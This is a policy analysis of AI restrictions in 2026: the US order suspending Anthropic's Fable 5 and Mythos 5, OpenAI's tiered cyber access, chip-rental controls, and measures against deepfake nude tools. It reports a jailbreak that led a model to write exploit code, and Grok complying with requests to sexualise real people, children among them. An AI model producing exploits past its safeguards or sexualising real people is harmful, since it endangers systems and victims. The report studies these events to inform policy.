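|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives an order barring foreign nationals from both |
| 12 June, late evening | Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, and cloud companies follow |

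According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address can suggest which country someone is in, but it doesn't show their nationality. Anthropic therefore cut off its American customers too, although the order did not target them.

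Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 am, about seven hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", a figure that presumably includes everyone who had access to Fable 5 in its first three days, even if they never used it.

### What each side said

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the government's concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

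The government has published very little of its side, so most of what the public knows about its reasons comes from Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that a US official confirmed the order, and calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a 26 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations.

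Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak added nothing to what people could already do. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. This applies the marginal-risk argument to a single jailbreak, since taking Fable 5 away would not have stopped a criminal who could get the same result from Kimi K2.7.

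The argument is persuasive about the particular flaws in Amazon's report, but it does not settle whether someone could have developed the same trick into a way to reach the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5. Anthropic says testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. It also says it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still find nothing dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers had got only into this "safety margin". But in its first statement it mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws and left out the exploit code, so officials who had just read about that code had some reason to want more than the company's word.

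Acting on thin evidence is easier to defend when the order is against a hosted model, because a government can reverse it. In this case the reversal took 18 days, although Anthropic had published its rebuttal on the first evening. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Kahn reports that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought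 it on itself by describing its product as a munition. The published facts are consistent with all three explanations.

### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards did not create an emergency.

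The change also affected ordinary users, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that the model was also refusing basic biology questions. Anthropic had already required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. A company that had carefully checked Fable 5 in early June could find in July that the product with the same name behaved differently.

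The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic says it will give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It also promises to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to help with a voluntary industry standard.

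With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It has four criteria:

- how much more the jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first criterion, and a government using the scale would probably not have restricted access to Fable 5. That outcome would suit Anthropic, but the criterion is sensible whoever proposes it. Its weakness is that scoring takes time, and an official who fears an imminent attack has to decide before the results are in.

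The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received it. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI released it more widely in July. A developer has a strong reason to agree to such a request after watching a competitor lose its best product overnight. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

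### What people could use instead

Most people had good substitutes. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online, as did its competitors' models. A shop manager could have forecast sales with any of them and might not have noticed the difference.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software to look for every internal tool, agent and sales platform that might send requests to the two models. It also advised them to work out which foreign employees could reach the models, even indirectly.

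The order was meant to keep hacking abilities from attackers, but it took Mythos 5, the least restricted version, from people who were using it for defence. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The defenders had had it for only three days, so they probably did not yet depend on it. But the government took two weeks to lift the restriction for some American defenders, and the rest waited longer.

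No such order could have recalled an open-weight model. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its hacking ability was well below that of Mythos 5, but if officials had found something alarming in it, they could at most have pressed American hubs and hosts to stop offering it. Copies already downloaded would have kept working, without a new classifier like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5. The speed of the June shutdown is therefore evidence only about how quickly access to hosted models can be restricted.

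### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest hacking models for defensive work. The programme began in April with Mythos Preview. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the model went only to companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and repair flaws. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organisations at about 40.

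Anthropic could impose this limit alone and from the start. Nobody outside the group had ever had access, so nobody lost it and no customer's software stopped working. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reports that the partners moved up to Mythos 5 when the public got Fable 5. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class and got one with most of its hacking ability blocked.

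One reason for such caution is how quickly Mythos can write exploits. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in testing it needed 31 minutes to write one for a Windows flaw that was already public. Very few organisations install a security update that quickly.

But a group of 40 leaves out nearly every organisation that needs protection. Outsiders benefit when a partner repairs software they also use, but a hospital with an unusual booking system gets nothing unless a partner happens to examine that system. In June Anthropic was working on a more standard programme for vetted users but, according to Axios, had no clear timeline for it.

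### OpenAI's tiers and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has chosen to vet many more people. It started Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026, added higher levels in April, and introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak on 10 August. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI says it wants to equip trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. This is another preparation window, in which the developer decides who gets to prepare.

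The expansion came just after OpenAI delayed its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed Astra because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. OpenAI's description of its access levels now lists Astra among the general models that customers can use with standard safeguards.

| Level | Who qualifies | What they can use | Intended work |
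|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Astra and other general models, with standard safeguards | Reviewing and repairing code, planning for threats, general defence |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified defenders | Several general models with fewer refusals; Astra is not among those OpenAI lists | Defensive security work |
| Daybreak Red | Users approved for offensive testing | Specialised hacking models | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |

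Customers can ask the public version of Astra to find and fix weaknesses in a program. Judging by the work reserved for the higher tiers, it is likely to refuse to write a working attack, even to prove that a weakness matters. This boundary is awkward because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

Any individual or organisation may apply for the higher tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security capabilities and the defensive work they plan to do, and that approval is not automatic. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can also strengthen security for others. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, approved users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They turn on the reduced refusals with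 a switch in Codex, OpenAI's programming app.

Suppose the grocery manager worries that someone could break into the shop's till system. The manager operates the till, so they meet the permission rule. But the shop has no security staff to describe on the form, and fixing one till does little for anyone else. The manager will probably have to use standard Astra or pay a security company. Tiered access is meant for specialists, and non-specialists benefit only from what the specialists repair.

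### Complaints from defenders

Many people who defend computer systems for a living also find the limits too tight. Axios reported in August that the leading models were refusing a high share of their requests. In November, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reported some researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

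This complaint is partly right. Defenders can download the same open-weight models as attackers, so the rules don't leave them with worse tools, but tiered access was supposed to give them better ones. If Blue refuses so much that a security team goes back to a downloaded model, the team loses that advantage and OpenAI can no longer see its work. How often this happens depends on refusal rates among approved users, which would be useful for OpenAI to publish.

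Loosening the rules also adds risk, because more users mean more chances of a stolen login or a dishonest applicant. Suppose each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of letting an attacker in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 4% with 40 users (1 − 0.999<sup>40</sup>) and about 95% with 3,000. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so it should plan on leaks. It can close a leaked account, but it might not notice the leak until after the first attack.

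OpenAI has since added a more capable model to the programme. It announced this specialised model on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, a small group of Red customers got the model first, and OpenAI planned to include all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Also on 5 November, OpenAI gave all approved Red customers access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, 87 days after introducing it. The Vanguard USA reports stricter identity and account checks for the new model and extra monitoring of high-risk work.

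OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most hacking tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. So an outsider who got past Astra's safeguards would still have a weaker tool than the best-equipped defenders. Using two separate models is a stronger form of tiered access than using one model with two sets of rules, because a jailbreak cannot give Astra the capabilities of GPT-6 Cyber.

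The model's first results suggest that vetted access can do a lot of good. OpenAI says its researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The Linux search reportedly cost $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per flaw. Reports differ on how many of these flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the owners had patched all of them, while CNA says only that Mozilla had begun to release fixes and that OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

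These numbers also don't measure the effect of the restriction, because OpenAI's own staff did this work and would have had the model under any access policy. Judging the tiers would require knowing how many flaws outside defenders repaired because they had access, which a developer can count, and how many attacks outsiders failed to carry out because they lacked it, which a developer can only guess.

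### Rented chips

The third attempt targeted models that do not exist yet. The United States has for years stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips for training AI, but it did not clearly stop them from renting those chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China.

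A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in effect since 19 November, is meant to close this route. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit also applies to chips already installed. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a report from Reuters, puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls that limit notably low and says it is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule.

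BIS adds up the computing power that such companies get from a single data centre, or from several that share their work. A Chinese developer might therefore stay under the limit by renting 500 chips from each of ten unconnected centres. Those chips would be useful for answering customers' questions but much less so for training one very large model, which needs the chips to work closely together. The rule also covers rental through an intermediary and, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres that train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

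This measure works far more slowly than the June order. Data centres that were already renting out this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and BIS will decide each case separately. Any effect on the models that people can download will come later still.

The rule affects many people besides Chinese developers. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, and a data centre that can't provide enough information may lose its supply of chips. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of their intended use, with an exception for American-owned companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with narrower exceptions. A Brazilian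 hospital group that wants its own AI servers may now have to wait for a licence even if it has never had a Chinese customer. The Business Times reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries.

### Reported delays and inferred delays

Within days of the rule taking effect, news stories linked it to delayed Chinese AI models. The stories mix events, predictions and estimates, which are not equally reliable.

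| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Z.ai planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so by the 26th | Two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters |
| Better defences against distillation were part of the reason | One of those people |
| The chip rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027 | The same person's expectation |
| Moonshot's major releases could come at least 12 months apart instead of six | Moonshot's internal expectation if it loses all overseas computing, as described by one unnamed person |
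| Chinese models could fall nine months behind | An estimate in Tom's Hardware |

The rule is unlikely to have caused most of the delay reported in November, because BIS released it on 16 November, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished, and existing providers could continue until February. Some may have dropped Chinese customers early out of caution. But Reuters' source blamed distillation defences for part of the existing delay and mentioned the chip rule as a cause of possible further delay. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* goes further, attributing Z.ai's delay to reduced access to chips.

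Z.ai is also a poor example of dependence on rented chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese company Huawei on systems that use its chips. Z.ai also kept releasing models. It published the smaller GLM-5.4 in the same week that Reuters reported the delay, and claimed that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

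Ordinary technical problems also delay large models. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. The delay was indirectly linked to American policy, since DeepSeek might never have tried Huawei's chips if it had been free to buy any others. But Chinese officials had also encouraged DeepSeek to use them.

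The nine-month figure is a forecast, and nobody has measured such a gap. Tom's Hardware started from an estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind and assumed that distillation would get harder, but did not show how it arrived at nine months. Slower releases alone could add several months. If a developer's new model is *L* months behind when it comes out, and the next one follows *T* months later, the lag grows from *L* to *L* + *T* between releases, with an average of *L* + *T*/2. With *L* at three months, doubling *T* from six months to 12 raises the average lag from six months to nine, even though each new model is still three months behind at release. This assumes that no other developer releases a more capable model in the meantime, which is doubtful when half a dozen Chinese companies take turns in the lead.

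People who think chip controls are useless make a similar mistake in the other direction. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, a 2025 opinion piece, points out that the United States put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025 and that the company released a highly competitive model about six months later. The restrictions did not stop Z.ai, but the release doesn't show whether the company would have built a better model, or released it sooner, with all the chips it wanted.

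### How developers adapt

Chinese developers have several substitutes, but none is as good as what they had. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting in Europe may not help for long, since the licence rule applies worldwide. One unnamed source says that Moonshot has also begun distilling models from Google and Meta, because Anthropic and OpenAI have made theirs harder to copy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but said the move to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

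Chip shortages may also give developers a reason to publish their weights. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes how Moonshot struggled to serve its customers after launching Kimi K2, and argues that open release helps because companies with better access to chips can run the model instead. A government that wants fewer powerful models available for download should count this as a possible drawback of the rule, which also does nothing about models already released.

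The effects of the chip rule and the distillation defences should become easier to separate during 2027, which Triolo calls "a critical year". If the chip rule is slowing Chinese developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, which rent more chips overseas, should fall further behind their old pace than Z.ai and DeepSeek. If all four slow down by about the same amount, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the distillation defences. Four companies are a very small sample, and Moonshot may distort the comparison by finding chips in Europe, but this would still be better evidence than one late model and an unnamed source.

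## Tools that make sexual images of real people

In 2023, schoolchildren were already using software that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Publishing such pictures became a federal crime in the United States two years later, and the European Union banned the tools a year after that. Anthropic and OpenAI could restrict their best hacking models because hardly anyone outside the two companies had used them yet, but companies and governments had no time to prepare for fake-nude software. Their record is therefore evidence of what restrictions can still do once a harmful capability is in general use.

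### How the tools reached people with no skill

The early tools swapped one face for another and took expertise to use. As a result, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a small number of skilled people made the pictures, mostly of famous women. Open image models widened access from 2022, because people could download one and run it at home. Hobbyists then trained add-on models, small files that adjust a large model so that it imitates a particular person or style, and shared them on model hubs. Businesses put similar technology behind websites and apps that ask only for a photograph, so their customers need to know very little about image models. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 of these services.

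*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, has the best count of the add-on models. It covers every model that uploaders labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub for image models, from the hub's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. There were 34,439 of them, downloaded 14.9 million times in total, or about 430 times each on average. Almost 2,400 appeared in December 2024. Only 2,804 people uploaded the models, and one of them uploaded 975.

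Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand to find out whom such models depict. Of these, 2,083 imitated a real person, and 96% of those imitated women. One model labelled "Celebrity" depicted someone who wasn't famous, a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The study can't show how many of the models people used to make sexual images. Uploaders labeled 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and gave well under 1% an explicit label, but they had a reason to be discreet. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. In practice, it applied this rule to the sample pictures on its site and not to what a model could produce after someone downloaded it, so a model advertised with a clothed portrait could stay up. Download counts don't show how many pictures people made either, because one copy can produce thousands or none.

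### Victims

Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts from an anonymous forum in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual images and videos made with AI. People who were not celebrities appeared in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the difference arises because one of the earlier studies covered a marketplace that accepted only celebrities. The software that separated celebrities from everyone else was also right only 88% of the time in a test, so it is uncertain whether ordinary people were the majority. They were clearly a large share, which fits the change in technology from add-on models, which need a collection of photographs for training, to newer tools that can work from one.

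*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) reports that pupils at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have made sexual images of classmates since 2023. There are at least 600 known victims, and a single North American case involved more than 60. These are only the cases that adults found out about, and surveys cited by Hawkins and colleagues suggest there are many more. In the United States, 15% of high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers said they had some experience of one. The American figure exaggerates the number of victims, since hundreds of pupils at one school can hear of the same picture. None of these figures measures how many pupils have used the tools.

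### Grok

In January 2026 Grok, the mainstream chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started doing the same thing. Users of the social network X asked it to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or in other sexualised ways, and it complied. The subjects included children and, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, Sweden's deputy prime minister.

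Estimates of the scale vary widely. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* gives a figure of about three million sexualised images in 11 days, 22,000 of them involving children. *Letting AI strip women is a new form of gender-based violence* (2026), by the EPP Group, a political group in the European Parliament, reports that Grok created and posted 4.4 million images in nine days, though they may not all have been sexual. Oliver Marsh of the watchdog AlgorithmWatch told EESC Info, a newsletter from an EU advisory body, that one research group had found tens of thousands of such posts and another potentially millions. X could presumably settle the question from its own records, but Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked his group's research.

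If the estimate of three million is roughly right, Grok made about 270,000 sexualised images a day, while Cui and colleagues found fewer than 600 a day on the forum. The comparison is loose because many of Grok's images showed swimwear, while the forum's were explicit. Still, a closed service with a huge audience evidently produced far more sexualised images in under two weeks than a forum of dedicated enthusiasts did.

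The abuse on Grok could also stop sooner, because a change on the company's servers reaches every user at once. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, an article on a gaming site, reports that X announced new limits on Grok's image tool after the outcry and that several countries restricted access to X. UA.News describes the episode as brief, but the published accounts don't give the dates of xAI's changes or show how well the limits worked. xAI could have prevented the abuse from the first day, so keeping the model on its developer's servers protected these women only once xAI decided to act.

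Nobody could do the same for the downloaded models. Cui and colleagues examined an archive that keeps models after they are removed from other sites. Of the sexual models that forum users shared through it, 63% had disappeared from their original hub at least once, and all of those were still available through other links.

### Hub bans and payment companies

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site lost its card processor on 23 May, so users could no longer buy its currency or start memberships. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a second hub restricted such models two months later, also under pressure from payment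 companies.

The payment companies thus got results within weeks from businesses that had tolerated these models for years, because the hubs needed the revenue. The people who made the models mostly did not, since their "Celebrity" models on Civitai had earned only about $1,500 in tips altogether. Cutting off card payments therefore works against a hub but does not stop a volunteer who shares files for free. It is also a crude power for private companies to hold, because people who lose a lawful service have no vote on the decision and usually cannot appeal it.

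Users responded by moving the banned models to Hugging Face, where they had put more than 5,000 by July 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so most of the models did not reappear on Hugging Face, though those most in demand may well have. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when journalists sent the company a list of models, it removed only some of them. A year later, the non-profit AI Forensics found that tools hosted on the site could still make sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

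Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in talk of models and related files on another part of the anonymous forum in July and August 2025, and suggest that the ban may have driven people there. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with normal activity beforehand. People who went to the forum without skills mostly didn't get the pictures they wanted. Of 17,702 requests for a picture, the researchers could match only 62 to a reply that supplied one. Their method may miss some, and a few users did learn to make the pictures from others on the forum. But moving to a new site is much harder for non-specialists than for the people who supply them, which is a reason to think that the bans prevented some harm even though the files survived.

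Hubs can keep more abusive models off their sites when they check models before publishing them. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there built to make photorealistic pictures of minors.

### App stores, search engines and advertisements

People who can't run a model at home need help finding an app. Apple and Google both ban apps that undress people, and in November 2025 the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found none in their stores that openly advertised this purpose. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* tested apps instead of relying on their descriptions. It downloaded the top ten results for several obvious searches and found that roughly 40% of the apps could show a woman nude or scantily clad. Both stores had also run advertisements for such apps beside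 some of the results. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores*, many developers get these apps into the stores by writing a tame description there and advertising the real use on pornographic sites.

Removing apps has not solved the problem. In January 2026 Apple said it had taken down 24 apps after researchers found 47. In April Android Authority's *Apple and Google reportedly point users to ‘nudify’ apps despite banning them* (2026) reported 18 in Apple's store and 20 in Google's, which together had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. Many of those downloads must have been for harmless uses, such as putting a friend's face on a film star. Apple and Google could still run the same test as an outside watchdog before an app goes on sale.

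Published evidence suggests that search engines have done less. An audit described by 404 Media found that Google, Yahoo and Bing each led to a working tool within the first 20 results. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the three companies to block such tools, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). That November, Offlimits found that Google's first results still included lists of these tools.

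In June 2025, Meta announced new technology for detecting advertisements for these tools. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 on Meta's platforms from February 2026 onwards. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but the advertisements had reached millions of people, some of them before the removals. A removal rate is of little use without the number of people who saw each advertisement before Meta removed it.

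### Lawsuits and new laws

A victim can sue only if she knows whom to sue, and on the forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied, more than 95% of posts carried no lasting identity. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, sought damages in 2024 over fake pornographic images, yet Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that other fake pictures of her were still circulating over the past year. xAI also went to court in July 2026, seeking to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for such apps or for Musk, considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

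The American federal law, the Take It Down Act, deals with pictures, while the new EU rule deals with the tools that make them.

| | Take It Down Act (United States) | Ban under the AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Knowingly publishing an intimate image of someone without consent, or threatening to | Supplying an AI system meant to make such images, or one without reasonable safeguards against it; using a system for this purpose |
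| In force since | 19 May 2025 for publishers; 19 May 2026 for platforms | 2 December 2026 |
| Duty on companies | Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Suppliers must add safeguards or leave the market |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; $53,088 per violation for platforms | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Who enforces it | Prosecutors; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | National authorities; the EU's AI Office |

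The American law leaves large gaps. A fake counts only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real picture, and National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) notes that an ordinary swimsuit photo would probably not qualify as intimate, which would exclude many of Grok's images. Medeiros and colleagues note that the law covers people who post the pictures and platforms that host them, but not those who supply the models, apps or lessons. The 48-hour removal deadline also starts only when the victim complains. Pictures of people who are not famous rarely leave the forum thread where they first appear, so the victims may never learn about them.

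According to Newsroom America, the FTC wrote to a dozen websites as soon as the platform duties began. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites complaints about platforms that miss the deadline. None of the sources cited here gives the number of pictures removed. There is some evidence that the law changed behaviour in an unhelpful way. Some experienced forum users told others that they now shared their more extreme material in private encrypted groups because they believed the law did not apply there.

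The EU ban is better aimed at non-specialists, because it applies to the app before anyone has uploaded a photograph. It also covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe (Euronews, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps. The Commission had asked both app stores similar questions in October 2025.

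That same day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still working, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators to enforce the ban, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. One day is far too soon to judge the ban. A fair test would be to count the visitors to those ten sites, and to any replacements, a year from now. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about safeguards. That seems likely, since they have turnover to lose, but an anonymous operator outside Europe may have nothing that a regulator can fine.

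### What carries over to other capabilities

Much of the harm here comes from people who act on impulse, so inconvenience can prevent a lot of it. Suppose 1,000 pupils would make a fake nude if it took a minute, but only 50 would if it took a weekend. Removing the apps from stores and search results would then spare up to 950 victims, even if every model remained available somewhere. Partial measures are worth much less against biological attacks, because someone planning one has already accepted months of work. The same inconvenience might deter a few curious people but none of the dangerous ones, and one successful attack could do more damage than all the pictures together.

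Taking down a picture the day after it is posted still limits who sees it, although it can't undo the first day's exposure. This remedy doesn't carry over to other harms either, since nothing similar can be done about a released virus and hardly anything about stolen data.

Governments can also learn from their mistakes more easily when harm is frequent and has identifiable victims. A regulator can compare the number of cases that schools report before and after it blocks an app. Biological attacks are too rare for such a comparison. Similarly, nobody can tell whether the June order against Anthropic prevented anything. Hacking is a mixed case, because small extortion attacks are common enough to count but attacks that shut down a country's hospitals are not.

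A ban on undressing apps would block almost no legitimate uses, whereas a ban on hacking models would also stop people from using them to defend computer systems.

The difficulty of recalling copies does carry over, and so does the behaviour of the companies that distribute them. Model hubs and app stores mostly acted when outsiders threatened their income or embarrassed them. A government that counts on such companies to contain a dangerous model should decide, before the model appears, what they must do.

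The largest hacking models still leave more room for control than image models do, because most people need a host to run them.

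## What laws and proposed rules can reach

Officials can enforce a law only against someone they can find. For AI tools, that usually means the developer before release, the company that hosts a model, the hub that distributes it, or the employer whose staff use it. The European Union, the United States and China have all written or proposed rules for advanced AI, but their rules target different parties.

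### Duties for developers in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops a model and offers it in Europe is the model's provider, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, the basic duties of providers of new general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have been to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

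Providers of open-source models can skip the documentation and the information for other companies. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have such a limit, so Llama models presumably don't qualify, although anyone can download them.

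An open-weight model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the EU's strictest duties probably apply to a few Chinese models.

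The threshold is based on how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cited for image recognition, developers could match a model that needed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations this year with one below the threshold within nine months. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model.

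Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could work as quickly on a hosted model as the American order against Anthropic did in June, but it wouldn't reach existing copies of an open-weight model.

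The Commission therefore has to act before publication if it wants to stop an open-weight model. It may have time to do so, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the provider can learn this during training. But the provider doesn't need permission to publish.

### A small firm that adapts a downloaded model

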